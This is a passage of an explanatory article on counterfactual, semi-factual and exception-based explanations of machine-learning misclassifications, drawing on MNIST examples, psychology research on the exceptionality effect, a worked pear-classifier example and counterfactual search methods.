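# Counterfactual and exception-based explanations of machine-learning mistakes

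## What are counterfactual and exception-based explanations?

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning prediction shows a change to the case that would lead to a different prediction. If a program mistakes a handwritten 8 for a 3, a counterfactual is a slightly redrawn figure that the program classifies as an 8, and the difference between the two drawings is the explanation. An exception-based explanation points to something unusual, either a feature of the figure that 8s seldom have or an odd example in the program's training data. Both belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the predictions of opaque models understandable to people. Researchers use them for both right and wrong predictions, but an explanation of a wrong prediction has to answer a different question.

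### One wrong digit

Kenny and Keane (2020) work through this case in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*. Their model is a classifier, a program that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list, here the ten digits. It is a neural network trained on MNIST, a public collection of labelled images of handwritten digits. For one test image labelled 8, the network returns 3. This is a misclassification, a prediction whose class differs from the correct label.

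The network gets to its answer in two stages. A series of layers converts the pixels into a list of numbers, the latent features, and the last layer works from those numbers alone. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, write that last step out. Call the list of latent features $z$. For each class $c$ the last layer holds a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and from them it computes a class score:

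$$l_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$$

A function called softmax then converts the ten scores into ten positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. For the misclassified digit, the score for 3 was higher than the score for 8.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. Between 3 and 8 it lies where the two scores tie:

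$$(w_8 - w_3) \cdot z + (b_8 - b_3) = 0$$

The points where the network scores 8 and 3 equally form a flat surface in the space of latent features. The network scores 8 higher on one side and 3 higher on the other, and the misclassified 8 lies on the side where 3 scores higher. With ten classes, the tie matters only where no third digit outscores both, which is why Chowdhury and colleagues need a numerical search when there are many classes.

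Training determines where the decision boundary lies. The training distribution is the mix of images the network learned from, meaning which ways of writing each digit occurred and how often. A rare way of writing 8 had little effect on the weights, so training did little to place such 8s on the correct side of the boundary. This is the basic reason to look at unusual features when a model makes a mistake. An unusual feature may not be the cause, though, since networks also misclassify ordinary images.

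### Factual, counterfactual and semi-factual explanations

Suppose a bank's program refuses a customer's request for a $70,000 loan. A factual explanation cites a similar case with the same outcome, such as an earlier customer with the same profile who asked for the same amount and was also refused. Aryal and Keane (2026) give examples of the other two kinds in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*. The counterfactual explanation is that the customer would have got the loan if she had asked for $68,000. A semi-factual explanation changes the case but keeps the outcome, as in "Even if you had asked for $10,000, we would still have refused."

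Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, put counterfactuals and semi-factuals side by side in symbols. Let $h(x)$ be the model's prediction for a case $x$, and let $x'$ range over the permitted alternatives:

$$\mathrm{CF}(x) = \arg\min_{x':\, h(x') \neq h(x)} \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \qquad \mathrm{SF}(x) = \arg\max_{x':\, h(x') = h(x)} \mathrm{dist}(x, x')$$

A counterfactual is the nearest case with a different prediction, and a semi-factual is the farthest case with the same prediction. Poché and colleagues take the alternatives from the training set, so they are always real examples. Kenny and Keane generate new images, which can be closer to the original but may not look like digits. How to search for the smallest change, or minimal edit, is a separate topic.

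*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that semi-factuals have no agreed formal definition, because changing the input as much as possible conflicts with changing as few features as possible so that a person can follow. Aryal and Keane change one key feature as much as they can and keep the rest nearly constant. Kenny and Keane make the same modifications as for a counterfactual but stop before the prediction flips. Chowdhury and colleagues draw a straight line from an image's latent features through the decision boundary to their reflection on the other side. Any point on the line before the boundary is a semi-factual, and any point beyond it, up to the reflection, is a counterfactual.

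All three kinds apply to errors. Kenny and Keane explain a 6 misclassified as a 1 by showing the nearest training image, measured in latent features, that the network also classifies as a 1. Such an example is easy to grasp, but viewers can easily misread it. Poché and colleagues point out that if two objects are both red and round, a viewer may credit the colour for the match when the model used the shape. A counterfactual reduces this ambiguity by showing a particular difference. For the misclassified 8, the difference is a cursive stroke that turns the figure into a plausible 8. A semi-factual for the same image would be a visibly altered figure that the network still classifies as a 3, which would suggest that the altered features were not decisive. Aryal and Keane interpret the $10,000 refusal the same way. They reason that if even so small a loan is refused, the amount was probably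 not the main problem, and the customer should look at her credit score.

### Why 3 rather than 8?

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued that "why?" is an incomplete question. Tim Miller's survey of that literature, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives the full form as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what did not (the foil). Different foils call for different answers. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action equally well.

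A foil also makes the answer shorter. In the survey's example, a program sorts pictures of arthropods, and someone asks why it labelled one a beetle rather than a spider. It is enough to point out that the animal has six legs instead of eight. The answer can leave out the wings, the eyes and the lack of a stinger, which a complete explanation of why the animal is a beetle would include.

People usually ask for explanations when something surprises them, and the foil is whatever they expected instead. When a model misclassifies an 8 as a 3, a person who knows the correct label asks why it predicted 3 rather than 8. The counterfactual must therefore reach class 8, which is called the target class. Kenny and Keane call the choice of target trivial for a wrong prediction, since it is the correct label. Chowdhury and colleagues choose the target in the same way for a picture of a coat that their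 network classifies as a shirt. With "coat" as the target, their method removes a checked pattern from the garment. Many shirts in that dataset have checks, so the result suggests that the pattern may have misled the network.

When an 8 is classified correctly, there is no obvious foil. It could be contrasted with any of the nine other digits, and "why 8 rather than 3?" and "why 8 rather than 0?" have different answers. Kenny and Keane alter the image step by step to weaken the prediction, and use the first class the network switches to as the foil. This is a reasonable default, but the foil then depends on the search procedure rather than on a question someone asked.

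When explaining an error, the foil has to be a class that the model can return. If the arthropod program labels an octopus a spider, the only answer to "why not octopus?" is that octopus isn't one of its classes, and no change to the picture will produce that prediction. The foil is also easy to confuse with the counterfactual. The foil is an outcome (the class 8), while the counterfactual in this field is the altered image that would produce that outcome.

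One can also ask a second contrastive question about a mistake. Miller's later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), separates "why P rather than Q?", where Q never happened, from "why P here but Q there?", where both happened in different situations. For the digit, the second form is "why did the network classify this 8 as a 3 when it got those other 8s right?" A redrawn image is a natural answer to the first form, while the second calls for comparing this 8 with the others to look for what is unusual about it.

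### Unusual compared with what?

"Exception" has two senses here. An exceptional feature is a feature value that is improbable within some reference group, such as a latent feature that is far higher than normal for images of the digit 8. An outlying case is a whole example that lies far from most others in a reference group. An image can be an outlying case without having any exceptional feature if many of its features are slightly unusual.

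Both senses require a specified comparison group. Kenny and Keane compare each latent feature of the misclassified image with the training images that the network classifies as 8s, and count a value as exceptional if its probability in that group is below 0.05. The same value might be unremarkable among images of all ten digits. They use the network's own predictions to form the group, including any that are wrong, because they want to know what the network treats as a normal 8.

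Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested how much the choice of comparison group matters when whole cases are compared. They scored images by how far their latent features lay from those of training images, and used the score and the network's confidence to predict which classifications were wrong. One version compared each image with the entire training set, and another compared it only with training images of the class the network had predicted. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural images that are hard for such networks, comparison with the predicted class improved the error predictions for every network they tried. Comparison with the whole training set helped less, and it made the predictions worse for one network.

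The two papers therefore compare a misclassified example with different groups. Kenny and Keane's method looks for what is unusual about the digit compared with other 8s, while Shin and Kim's looks for what is unusual about it compared with 3s. The same image can be unusual in both ways, but only Kenny and Keane's comparison requires knowing that the digit is really an 8.

### Changing the input, the training data or the model

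A prediction depends on the input, the examples the model learned from, and the model's internal parts. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities developed around each of these, with different vocabularies but similar methods. One can imagine changing any one of the three while holding the other two fixed, and each change addresses a different question about an error.

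Varying the input means asking how the image would have had to differ for this network to return 8. The answer is the counterfactual explanation defined above. It doesn't explain how the network came to depend on the stroke.

A counterfactual explanation can vary the training data to test whether the network would have been right if it had learned from other examples. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. In one case, a classifier marked a film review as negative although it praised the film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". Removing a single training example would have corrected the error. That example was a hostile review that complained of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy" and shared little with the favourable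 review except some vocabulary.

This example is not typical. Yang and colleagues found a set that was enough to flip the prediction for 78% of film reviews when the classifier used simple word features, but the sets contained 151 reviews on average. For student essays, they found one only 12% of the time. They tested only simple linear classifiers. Several different sets may each be enough to flip the same prediction, so being in one does not make an example the only cause of that prediction. It does not make the example an outlier either. The hostile review mattered because it resembled the test review, and nothing suggests that it was unusual among hostile reviews. An explanation that cites "unusual training cases" has to show both that the cases influenced the prediction and that they were far from the other examples.

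Varying the model means asking what it would have returned with some of its parts switched off. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) estimates how switching off each of 22,720 components of an image classifier would affect its output. The classifier labelled one picture of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and setting three components to zero, about 0.01% of the total, corrected the label. The same method corrected every misclassified image in a standard test set, one at a time, with a median drop in overall accuracy of no more than 0.2%. Shah and colleagues warn that setting a component to zero puts the network into a state that did not occur in training. Correcting an error this way is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the component was at fault.

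### Explaining an error and detecting one

Everything described so far assumes that someone has already compared the prediction with the correct label. Systems in daily use mostly run without labels, so they need failure detection, which means picking out the predictions that are probably wrong. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the system computes a confidence score for each prediction and flags those that score below a set threshold. The standard score is the largest softmax probability. If a network assigns a probability of 0.99 to 3 when the digit is an 8, no workable threshold will catch the mistake.

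An explanation could help readers catch a mistake by showing that the model relied on the wrong thing. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this for saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that counted most towards a prediction. They used two X-ray classifiers, 303,768 decisions from each, and images from the training hospital and from hospitals elsewhere in the USA and in Vietnam. For every decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest and added that number to a detector based on confidence. They scored the detector by the chance that it ranks a correct decision above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork. With the detector calibrated at the training hospital, adding the map measure never raised the score by more than 0.011, and it lowered the score by 0.023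 for one model's positive findings in Vietnam. Saliency maps are not counterfactuals, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that a plausible explanation cannot be presumed to signal a correct answer.

A counterfactual aimed at the correct label can't be used to flag a possible mistake, because building it requires knowing that label. Unusualness can be used this way if it is measured against the predicted class. On their main measure, Shin and Kim's combined score matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 test conditions, though the gains were often small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same network. A high unusualness score only gives the operator a reason to look at the image again; it doesn't identify the correct class or the stroke that caused the mistake.

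## How are counterfactuals and exceptions related?

People often explain a mishap by imagining it without whatever was unusual about it. A driver who crashes on an unfamiliar road thinks "if only I had gone home the usual way". This thought is a counterfactual that removes an exception, the unfamiliar route. Psychologists call this tendency the exceptionality effect. Kenny and Keane took it from reviews by the psychologist Ruth Byrne and based PIECE, their method of explaining an image classifier's mistakes, on it. The experiments behind the effect show why counterfactuals and exceptions are related, but also give some reasons for caution.

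### Undoing an accident

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that people answer many questions about events by running a mental simulation and noticing how easily it reaches a given outcome. To test whether A caused B, for example, a person can undo A in the simulation and see whether B still happens. Most events can be undone in many ways, and Kahneman and Tversky wanted to know which ones people choose.

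They told students about Mr Jones, a banking executive who died on his way home from work. He braked, as was his habit, for an amber light he could easily have driven through, and as he set off again a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version, Mr Jones had left the office at his regular time but had taken an unusual route, the shore road, for the view. In the other, he drove his regular route but had left early to do some chores. The students (62 for the first version and 61 for the second) then completed the sentence "If only ..." as his family might have done. The table shows the published counts of their first answers, which are best read as approximate because they add up to slightly more than the number of students.

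| What the answer changed | Unusual route, regular time | Regular route, unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left | 2 | 16 |
| His stop at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The truck driver's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

Of the 59 answers that changed the route or the time, 49 replaced the unusual value with the normal one. Kahneman and Tversky call this a downhill change, which removes something surprising from the story. An uphill change adds something unlikely, and a horizontal change swaps one arbitrary value for another that is equally likely. Uphill changes were fairly rare, and no student made a horizontal one. For example, none had Mr Jones reach the crossing two or three seconds earlier, although that would have saved him.

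A search for the minimal edit tends to make slight adjustments to continuous quantities, the kind of change that no student made. It also normally uses a distance that is the same in both directions, whereas Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people see an exception as closer to the norm than the norm is to the exception. An algorithm's nearest counterfactual may therefore be one that a person would never think of.

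The unusual feature was not always the one people changed most often. When Mr Jones left early, only 16 answers changed the time he left, fewer than the 19 that changed his stop at the amber light and fewer than those that changed the truck driver. Mr Jones normally stopped at amber, so those 19 answers changed something routine, at least by his own habits rather than other drivers'.

Few students removed the drugged driver, which is also odd because most people would call him the cause. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to people's tendency to change whatever they are focusing on, and the students had Mr Jones's family in mind. In a follow-up with more detail about the driver, 68% of the students who answered for the driver's relatives removed him from the scene, compared with 28% of those who answered for Mr Jones's relatives. Similarly, explaining a misclassification with a redrawn image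 could draw attention to the image and away from the classifier.

### Norms and causes

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, developed these observations into a general account. They argue that people often judge an event against alternatives that the event itself brings to mind, rather than against a ready-made expectation. These alternatives, some remembered and some imagined, form the norm for the event. The normality of a value is its availability (how readily it comes to mind) divided by the availability of the most available value. An event is abnormal if alternatives to it come to mind easily.

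Normality in this sense differs from probability because one value can become more normal without any other becoming less normal. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering at least one other. Kenny and Keane's probability threshold is a reasonable substitute that a program can calculate, but it does not measure normality as the psychological theory describes it.

Kahneman and Miller add that a cause must be something that could easily have been otherwise. In an example they borrow from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, "oxygen caused the fire" makes sense only where there was some reason to regard the presence of oxygen as abnormal. A cause doesn't have to be rare, however. People explain odd driving by pointing out that the driver is young, elderly or female. None of these is unusual, but people imagine a middle-aged male driver by default.

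Another of Hart and Honoré's examples concerns a man with a stomach ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, and his doctor blames the ulcer. Kahneman and Miller read the wife and doctor as answering different questions, so the two could name different causes even if they agreed on every fact of the case. The wife compares today with other days, when her husband had the same ulcer but no indigestion, while the doctor compares this patient with other people.

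In the same year, the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed a closely related account, the abnormal conditions focus model. Many conditions are necessary for an event, meaning that it would not have happened without them. On this model, people call a necessary condition the cause if it is also abnormal compared with cases in which the event did not happen. A cause therefore has to meet both a counterfactual requirement, necessity, and an exception-based one, abnormality.

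Kahneman and Miller's own evidence shows that people do not always restore what is normal. In one experiment, participants saw the hands of two card players and had to reverse the result by changing one card. Strong hands are rarer than weak ones, so weakening the winning hand would have brought the situation closer to normal. A significant majority strengthened the losing hand instead, which suggests that people also like to imagine improvements. In another experiment, participants corrected a surprising entry in a list of weightlifters. Of those who changed a single number, 86% changed the weight lifted rather than the athlete's body weight, even though body weight was what had jumped on half of the forms. Kahneman and Miller explain that people take causes for granted and adjust effects.

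### How strong is the effect?

Much of the early evidence comes from questions that compare two people. Kahneman and Miller described two men who had similar car accidents, one on his regular route and the other on a route he took only for a change of scenery. Of 92 respondents, 82% expected the second man to be more upset. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, asked 342 people online the same question, and 81% gave that answer. They also repeated a question about two drivers robbed by hitchhikers. In the original, 88% of respondents expected more regret from the driver who almost never picked anyone up, and in the repeat, 92% did.

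The side-by-side format probably inflates these figures, because it draws attention to the one difference between the two people. Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman (2020) pooled 48 studies in *Impact of past behavior normality*. The difference between averages was 1.98 standard deviations in the 13 studies with side-by-side questions, but 0.60 in the 35 experiments where participants judged one kind of behaviour at a time. Most of those experiments measured regret or other reactions rather than counterfactual thoughts. The five that measured counterfactual thoughts gave an effect of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.70. This effect is modest and comes from few experiments, but it is the most relevant figure for anyone who wants to base an explanation method on how people generate counterfactuals.

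Kutscher and Feldman also asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much each car accident was a random coincidence. The average ratings were 5.74 and 5.67, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the participants apparently did not think the unusual route was more dangerous, even though most of them expected the man who took it to be more upset. He would presumably have missed that particular accident if he had gone the usual way, but this gives other drivers no reason to avoid the road. A counterfactual can therefore be true of one case without telling us anything about others. With a classifier, an engineer can check whether other cases with the same unusual feature fail too.

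Control also affects which events people imagine undoing. McCloy and Byrne (2000), in *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, found that people undo inappropriate controllable actions more than appropriate ones, and that they undo the inappropriate ones whether the outcome was exceptional or normal for the person concerned. Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) gave participants stories in which a cause and an enabler together led to a bad outcome. An enabler is a condition that allows a cause to have its effect, as oxygen allows a spark to start a fire. When a person in the story could control only one of the two, participants undid that one more often.

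Kutscher and Feldman's results suggest that control and exceptionality both contribute to regret. In one of their stories, a man walks into a shop during a robbery, is shot, and loses the use of his right arm. Participants rated his regret about going to that shop on a five-point scale. The average was 3.96 when it was his regular shop, 4.34 when he had gone there because his regular shop was closed, and 4.69 when he had wanted a change. The forced exception therefore increased regret, and the chosen one increased it more. In an earlier version of the experiment, the gap between the chosen and forced exceptions was smaller and could have been due to chance. Neither version reproduced an older finding that people award more compensation to a victim whose visit was out of the ordinary. Fillon and colleagues could not determine the role of control because they found only one usable result for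 exceptions outside a person's control.

A handwritten digit contains no actions, appropriate or inappropriate. A program that copies people's preference for normal values follows only one of the several rules that guide people, and that rule isn't always the strongest.

### Selecting a change and testing it

*Semifactual "Even If" Thinking* notes that people can construct a potentially infinite set of alternatives to any situation, so something must limit which ones they consider. A misclassified case raises the same problem because many different changes would correct the prediction. Distance and exceptionality are two ways to choose among them.

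We can usually tell whether a feature is unusual without asking how changing it would affect the prediction, although latent features are a partial exception because the network has to compute them first. Whether the feature made a difference depends on the classifier, so we have to change the feature and run the classifier again to find out. This is Kahneman and Tversky's test of undoing A to see whether B still happens, except that the classifier returns an actual prediction, while a person imagining the change has to guess the outcome.

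In symbols, let $x_i$ be the value of feature $i$ in a misclassified case, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the average and standard deviation of that feature in the reference group. Let $h$ be the classifier and $y$ the correct label. One simple version of the two conditions is

$$\text{unusual:}\quad \frac{|x_i - \mu_i|}{\sigma_i}\ \text{is large} \qquad\qquad \text{made a difference:}\quad h(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } \mu_i) = y$$

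Looking for exceptions, meaning unusual feature values, narrows down the changes worth trying, and counterfactuals test whether those values affected the prediction. A value can be unusual without affecting the prediction, and vice versa.

Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, combine the two conditions to explain bad sales forecasts for a retailer's shops. They assume that large errors come from feature values that were uncommon in the training data. Their program therefore draws replacement values from the range found among cases with reasonable forecasts, runs the model on each altered case, and keeps the alterations that bring the error below a set limit. This tests whether the replacements reduce the error, but not whether the uncommon values caused it. If the error has another source, normal values may fail to correct it, or may correct it anyway.

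### A misclassified pear

An invented example with two features shows how the conditions come apart. A classifier measures the elongation and greenness of a fruit and labels it a pear if the following score is positive:

$$s = 2 \times \text{elongation} + \text{greenness} - 6$$

Labelled pears average 3 on both features, with a standard deviation of 0.8 for elongation and 1 for greenness. One pear has an elongation of 1 and a greenness of 3. Its score is 2 + 3 − 6 = −1, so the classifier mislabels it. Its greenness is average, but its elongation is 2.5 standard deviations below average. If elongation follows a bell curve, only about 0.6% of pears are that round or rounder.

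The smallest edit, measured by straight-line distance, adds 0.4 to the elongation and 0.2 to the greenness, in proportion to their weights of 2 and 1. This brings the score to 0, and a slightly larger step in the same direction makes it positive. The edited fruit has an elongation of 1.4, which is two standard deviations below average, so the classifier would now accept a pear that is still unusually round.

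For this classifier, the smallest edit points in the same direction whatever is unusual about the pear. A pale pear of fairly normal shape, with an elongation of 2.4 and a greenness of 0.2, also scores −1. Its smallest edit is again +0.4 in elongation and +0.2 in greenness, even though the unusual feature is now greenness, at 2.8 standard deviations below average. The edit shows the distance to the decision boundary and the relative weight of the two features, but not how this pear differs from other pears.

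Setting the round pear's elongation to the average of 3 gives a score of 6 + 3 − 6 = +3. This is a much bigger change than necessary, since any elongation above 1.5 would be enough. But a person might explain the mistake this way, by saying that the classifier would have recognised the pear if it had been the usual shape. The elongation meets both conditions, because it was unusual and making it normal corrects the prediction.

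Because the score is a weighted sum, one can split it into the score of an average pear and the effect of each departure from the average:

$$s(x) = s(\mu) + \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. For the round pear, the score is 3 + 2 × (1 − 3) + 1 × (3 − 3) = −1. The average pear scores 3, the round shape subtracts 4, and the greenness makes no difference. A feature has no effect if either its weight or its departure from the average is zero, however large the other is. In a neural network, the effect of one feature usually depends on the values of others, so the score is seldom such a simple sum, but a feature's effect still depends on how far it departs from the average and how strongly the model responds to it.

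### When only one condition holds

Suppose that the round pear also has a stem five standard deviations longer than average, and that the classifier gives no weight to stem length. The stem ranks as the pear's most unusual feature, ahead of its elongation. But trimming it to the average length leaves the score at −1, so citing the stem would be a false explanation of the prediction. If long stems are typical of a rare variety that is also round, an engineer could still find more of the same errors by collecting long-stemmed pears, because stem length and shape would be linked in the data even though the classifier does not use stem length.

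Greenness is the opposite case. It was average, so a search for exceptions would miss it, but raising it slightly above 4 would flip the answer, because 2 + 4 − 6 = 0. That value is only about one standard deviation above the average. In Kahneman and Tversky's terms, this is an uphill change, and few people would accept "it was only as green as most pears" as the reason for the mistake.

The greenness counterfactual is useful to someone checking the classifier, though, because it shows that enough greenness can outweigh a very round shape. For example, a round green apple with an elongation of 1 and a greenness of 4.5 scores +0.5, so the classifier labels it a pear. Restoring the misclassified pear to a normal shape would not have revealed this weakness.

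Now suppose that the constant in the formula is −10 instead of −6. The average pear scores 6 + 3 − 10 = −1, so the classifier wrongly rejects it. Its features are already average, so setting them to their averages changes nothing. If the two features vary independently along bell curves, this classifier rejects about 70% of pears, compared with about 6% for the original. The round pear still has an exceptional feature, but making its elongation normal raises its score only from −5 to −1, so the classifier would still reject it.

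The average pear still has a counterfactual, and the smallest edit is again +0.4 and +0.2. That edit would bring the pear to the boundary, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the pear was too short and not green enough, when it was average in both respects. The edit changes only the fruit and holds the classifier fixed, so it cannot show that the constant is at fault.

The wife and the doctor in the parsnips example differed in much the same way. The average pear has no unusual feature, compared with other pears, that could explain the error. But the classifier's constant makes it unusually hard for a fruit to be classified as a pear, compared with a classifier that recognises most pears, and changing the constant back to −6 would correct the prediction. To find that exception, we need a reference group of classifiers, or at least need to check how many ordinary pears this one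 misclassifies.

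## How is a counterfactual computed for a wrong prediction?

The classifier in the pear example used two features, so one line of arithmetic was enough to find the smallest edit. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a neural network combines them in ways too complex to work through by hand, so a program has to search for an image that the network assigns to the correct class. The methods differ mainly in which images they search, and this largely determines what the explanation contains.

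### Retrieving a real example

The oldest approach is to search the training data. The program takes the training images that the network classifies as 8s, measures each one's distance from the misclassified 8, and returns the closest. Researchers call this image the nearest unlike neighbour. The program can measure distance in pixels or in latent features, and the two measures may select different images. For an error, it makes sense to accept only images that are also labelled 8, since the network may have misclassified a few other digits as 8s.

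*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) points out that the method depends on the training set containing a close enough example. If the closest 8 differs from the original in slant, thickness and shape, a viewer cannot tell which difference mattered. This is especially a problem for outliers.

### Searching for the smallest change

In 2018, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed constructing the counterfactual instead. Their method became the standard baseline. It searches for the image that minimises a quantity called the loss, which Delaney and colleagues write in essentially this form:

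$$L(x') = \big(f_t(x') - p\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |x_i - x'_i|$$

Here $x$ is the misclassified image, $x'$ is the altered one, and $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are their values at pixel $i$. The target class is $t$, $f_t(x')$ is the probability the network gives it for the altered image, and $p$ is the probability the search is meant to reach. The first term is large while the network gives the target class a low probability. The second term is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each change counts.

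The program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. This procedure, called gradient descent, is also used to train networks, but training adjusts the weights instead of the images. If $\lambda$ is too high, the image hardly changes and the prediction never flips, and if it is too low, the image changes more than necessary. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) found that a basic search of this kind took an average of 13 seconds per digit, most of it spent finding a workable balance between the two terms.

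The smallest edit also depends on how distance is measured. The round pear was one point short of the boundary. Elongation has a weight of 2, so adding 0.5 to it would make up the difference, while greenness would have to rise by 1. The smallest edit by Manhattan distance therefore changes only elongation, whereas the smallest edit by straight-line distance, used in the previous section, changed both features.

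Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of its values from their median. Changes to features that vary widely then count for less. For a bell curve, this deviation is about 0.67 times the standard deviation, so the elongation edit has a scaled size of 0.5 / 0.54 = 0.93 and the greenness edit has one of 1 / 0.67 = 1.48. If the standard deviation of greenness were 2 instead of 1, the scaled size of its edit would fall to 0.74, and the explanation would switch from the pear's shape to its colour even though the classifier was the same.

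The weighting does not work well on images of digits. Pixels near the margin are black in almost every image, so their median absolute deviation is zero and the program would have to divide by zero. Delaney and colleagues tested a version without the weights.

### Edits that nobody can see

Kenny and Keane show the image that a smallest-change search produced for the 8 that their network classified as a 3. The network classifies the new image as an 8, but a person can't see how it differs from the original. The loss doesn't require a visible difference, and slight changes to individual pixels can together move an image across the decision boundary.

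Such images were already familiar from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that computing a counterfactual is formally the same as computing an adversarial example, since both search for the closest input with a different prediction. They ask why people accept a counterfactual as an explanation but regard an adversarial example as a malfunction.

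Wachter and colleagues had noticed the similarity between counterfactuals and adversarial examples, and gave two reasons not to worry about it. First, they argued that research on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances, which favour tiny changes to many pixels. Browne and Swift reply with an experiment in which Su and colleagues changed only one pixel per image. The change was easy to see and caused a misclassification in most cases, but it explained nothing. Second, Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial images fall outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. Browne and Swift answer that such images still fool networks after someone has printed and photographed them, and that people may plant them on purpose.

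Browne and Swift themselves attribute the difference to what the changed quantities mean. A counterfactual about income is useful because the customer knows what income is and why a bank would care about it. The redness of one pixel has no such meaning. They conclude that counterfactuals will explain deep networks only if the inputs are meaningful or if researchers can find out what the network's hidden units stand for. In the second case, an explanation could cite a unit that responds to hubcaps. The evidence they review is mixed, since researchers had found one unit that responds to many kinds of sports ball but another that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

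The argument is convincing for single pixels, but less so for pictures. The cursive stroke in Kenny and Keane's preferred counterfactual is also made of pixels, and viewers recognise it immediately without knowing anything about the hidden units. The pixels have to change together in a recognisable pattern, which a search for the smallest change won't necessarily produce.

An invisible edit to a misclassified image can do the opposite of an adversarial attack by correcting the prediction. A misread 8 still looks like an 8 after the edit, but the network now classifies it correctly. This shows an engineer that the original image was close to the decision boundary. But if invisible edits can flip most of the network's predictions, most correctly classified images are also close to the boundary, so closeness doesn't explain why the network got this one wrong.

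One possible remedy is to make the network more robust by training it on adversarially altered images with their correct labels. If small changes no longer flip its predictions, its minimal edits must be larger and are more likely to be visible, though a visible edit can still be meaningless, as Su and colleagues' pixel was. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) proposes using a classifier that estimates its own uncertainty and searching for images with fairly low uncertainty, because uncertainty should be high for images unlike its training data and for images that could belong to more than one class. Both remedies require the right kind of classifier. If an engineer has to retrain the network to get a readable counterfactual, the new network may classify the 8 correctly, and its counterfactuals will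 not explain the old network's mistake.

### Keeping the search close to real images

Other methods leave the classifier as it is and restrict the search. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its code, and then rebuilds the image from the code. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds normal digits well and strange ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as a penalty for unrealistic counterfactuals:

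$$L_{AE} = \gamma\,\lVert x' - AE(x')\rVert^2$$

$AE(x')$ is the rebuilt image, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's weakness is that it ignores class. In an example from Van Looveren and Klaise, a search using this penalty altered an image of a 5 until the classifier returned 3. The altered digit still looked like a 5, and the autoencoder rebuilt it as a clear 5.

Their remedy is to pull the search towards a class prototype, a typical code for the target class. The program first runs the classifier on a sample of training images to sort them into classes. From the target class $t$, it then takes the images whose codes lie closest to the original's (five of them in the digit experiment) and averages those codes to get $\mathrm{proto}_t$. The new penalty is

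$$L_{proto} = \theta\,\lVert ENC(x') - \mathrm{proto}_t\rVert^2$$

where $ENC(x')$ is the code of the altered image and $\theta$ is another weight. By default, the method aims at whichever other class has the nearest prototype. For an 8 misclassified as a 3, that might be 5, so anyone explaining the error has to set the target to 8 themselves.

Van Looveren and Klaise tried the penalties on 500 randomly chosen test digits. The average search took 13.1 seconds with neither the autoencoder term nor the prototype term, 8.4 with only the autoencoder term, and 3.1 with only the prototype term. Both terms also made the counterfactuals more realistic on measures the two researchers devised. The improvement was much less obvious when Delaney and colleagues applied the prototype method to 50 misclassified digits. Its counterfactuals were still small alterations of the originals, not typical members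 of the target class.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, search among codes instead of pixels. Their method, Revise, uses a variational autoencoder, a type whose decoder can turn new codes into realistic examples. If $G(z)$ is the image that the decoder produces from code $z$, and $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the target class, the search minimises

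$$\ell\big(f(G(z)), t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert x - G(z)\rVert_1$$

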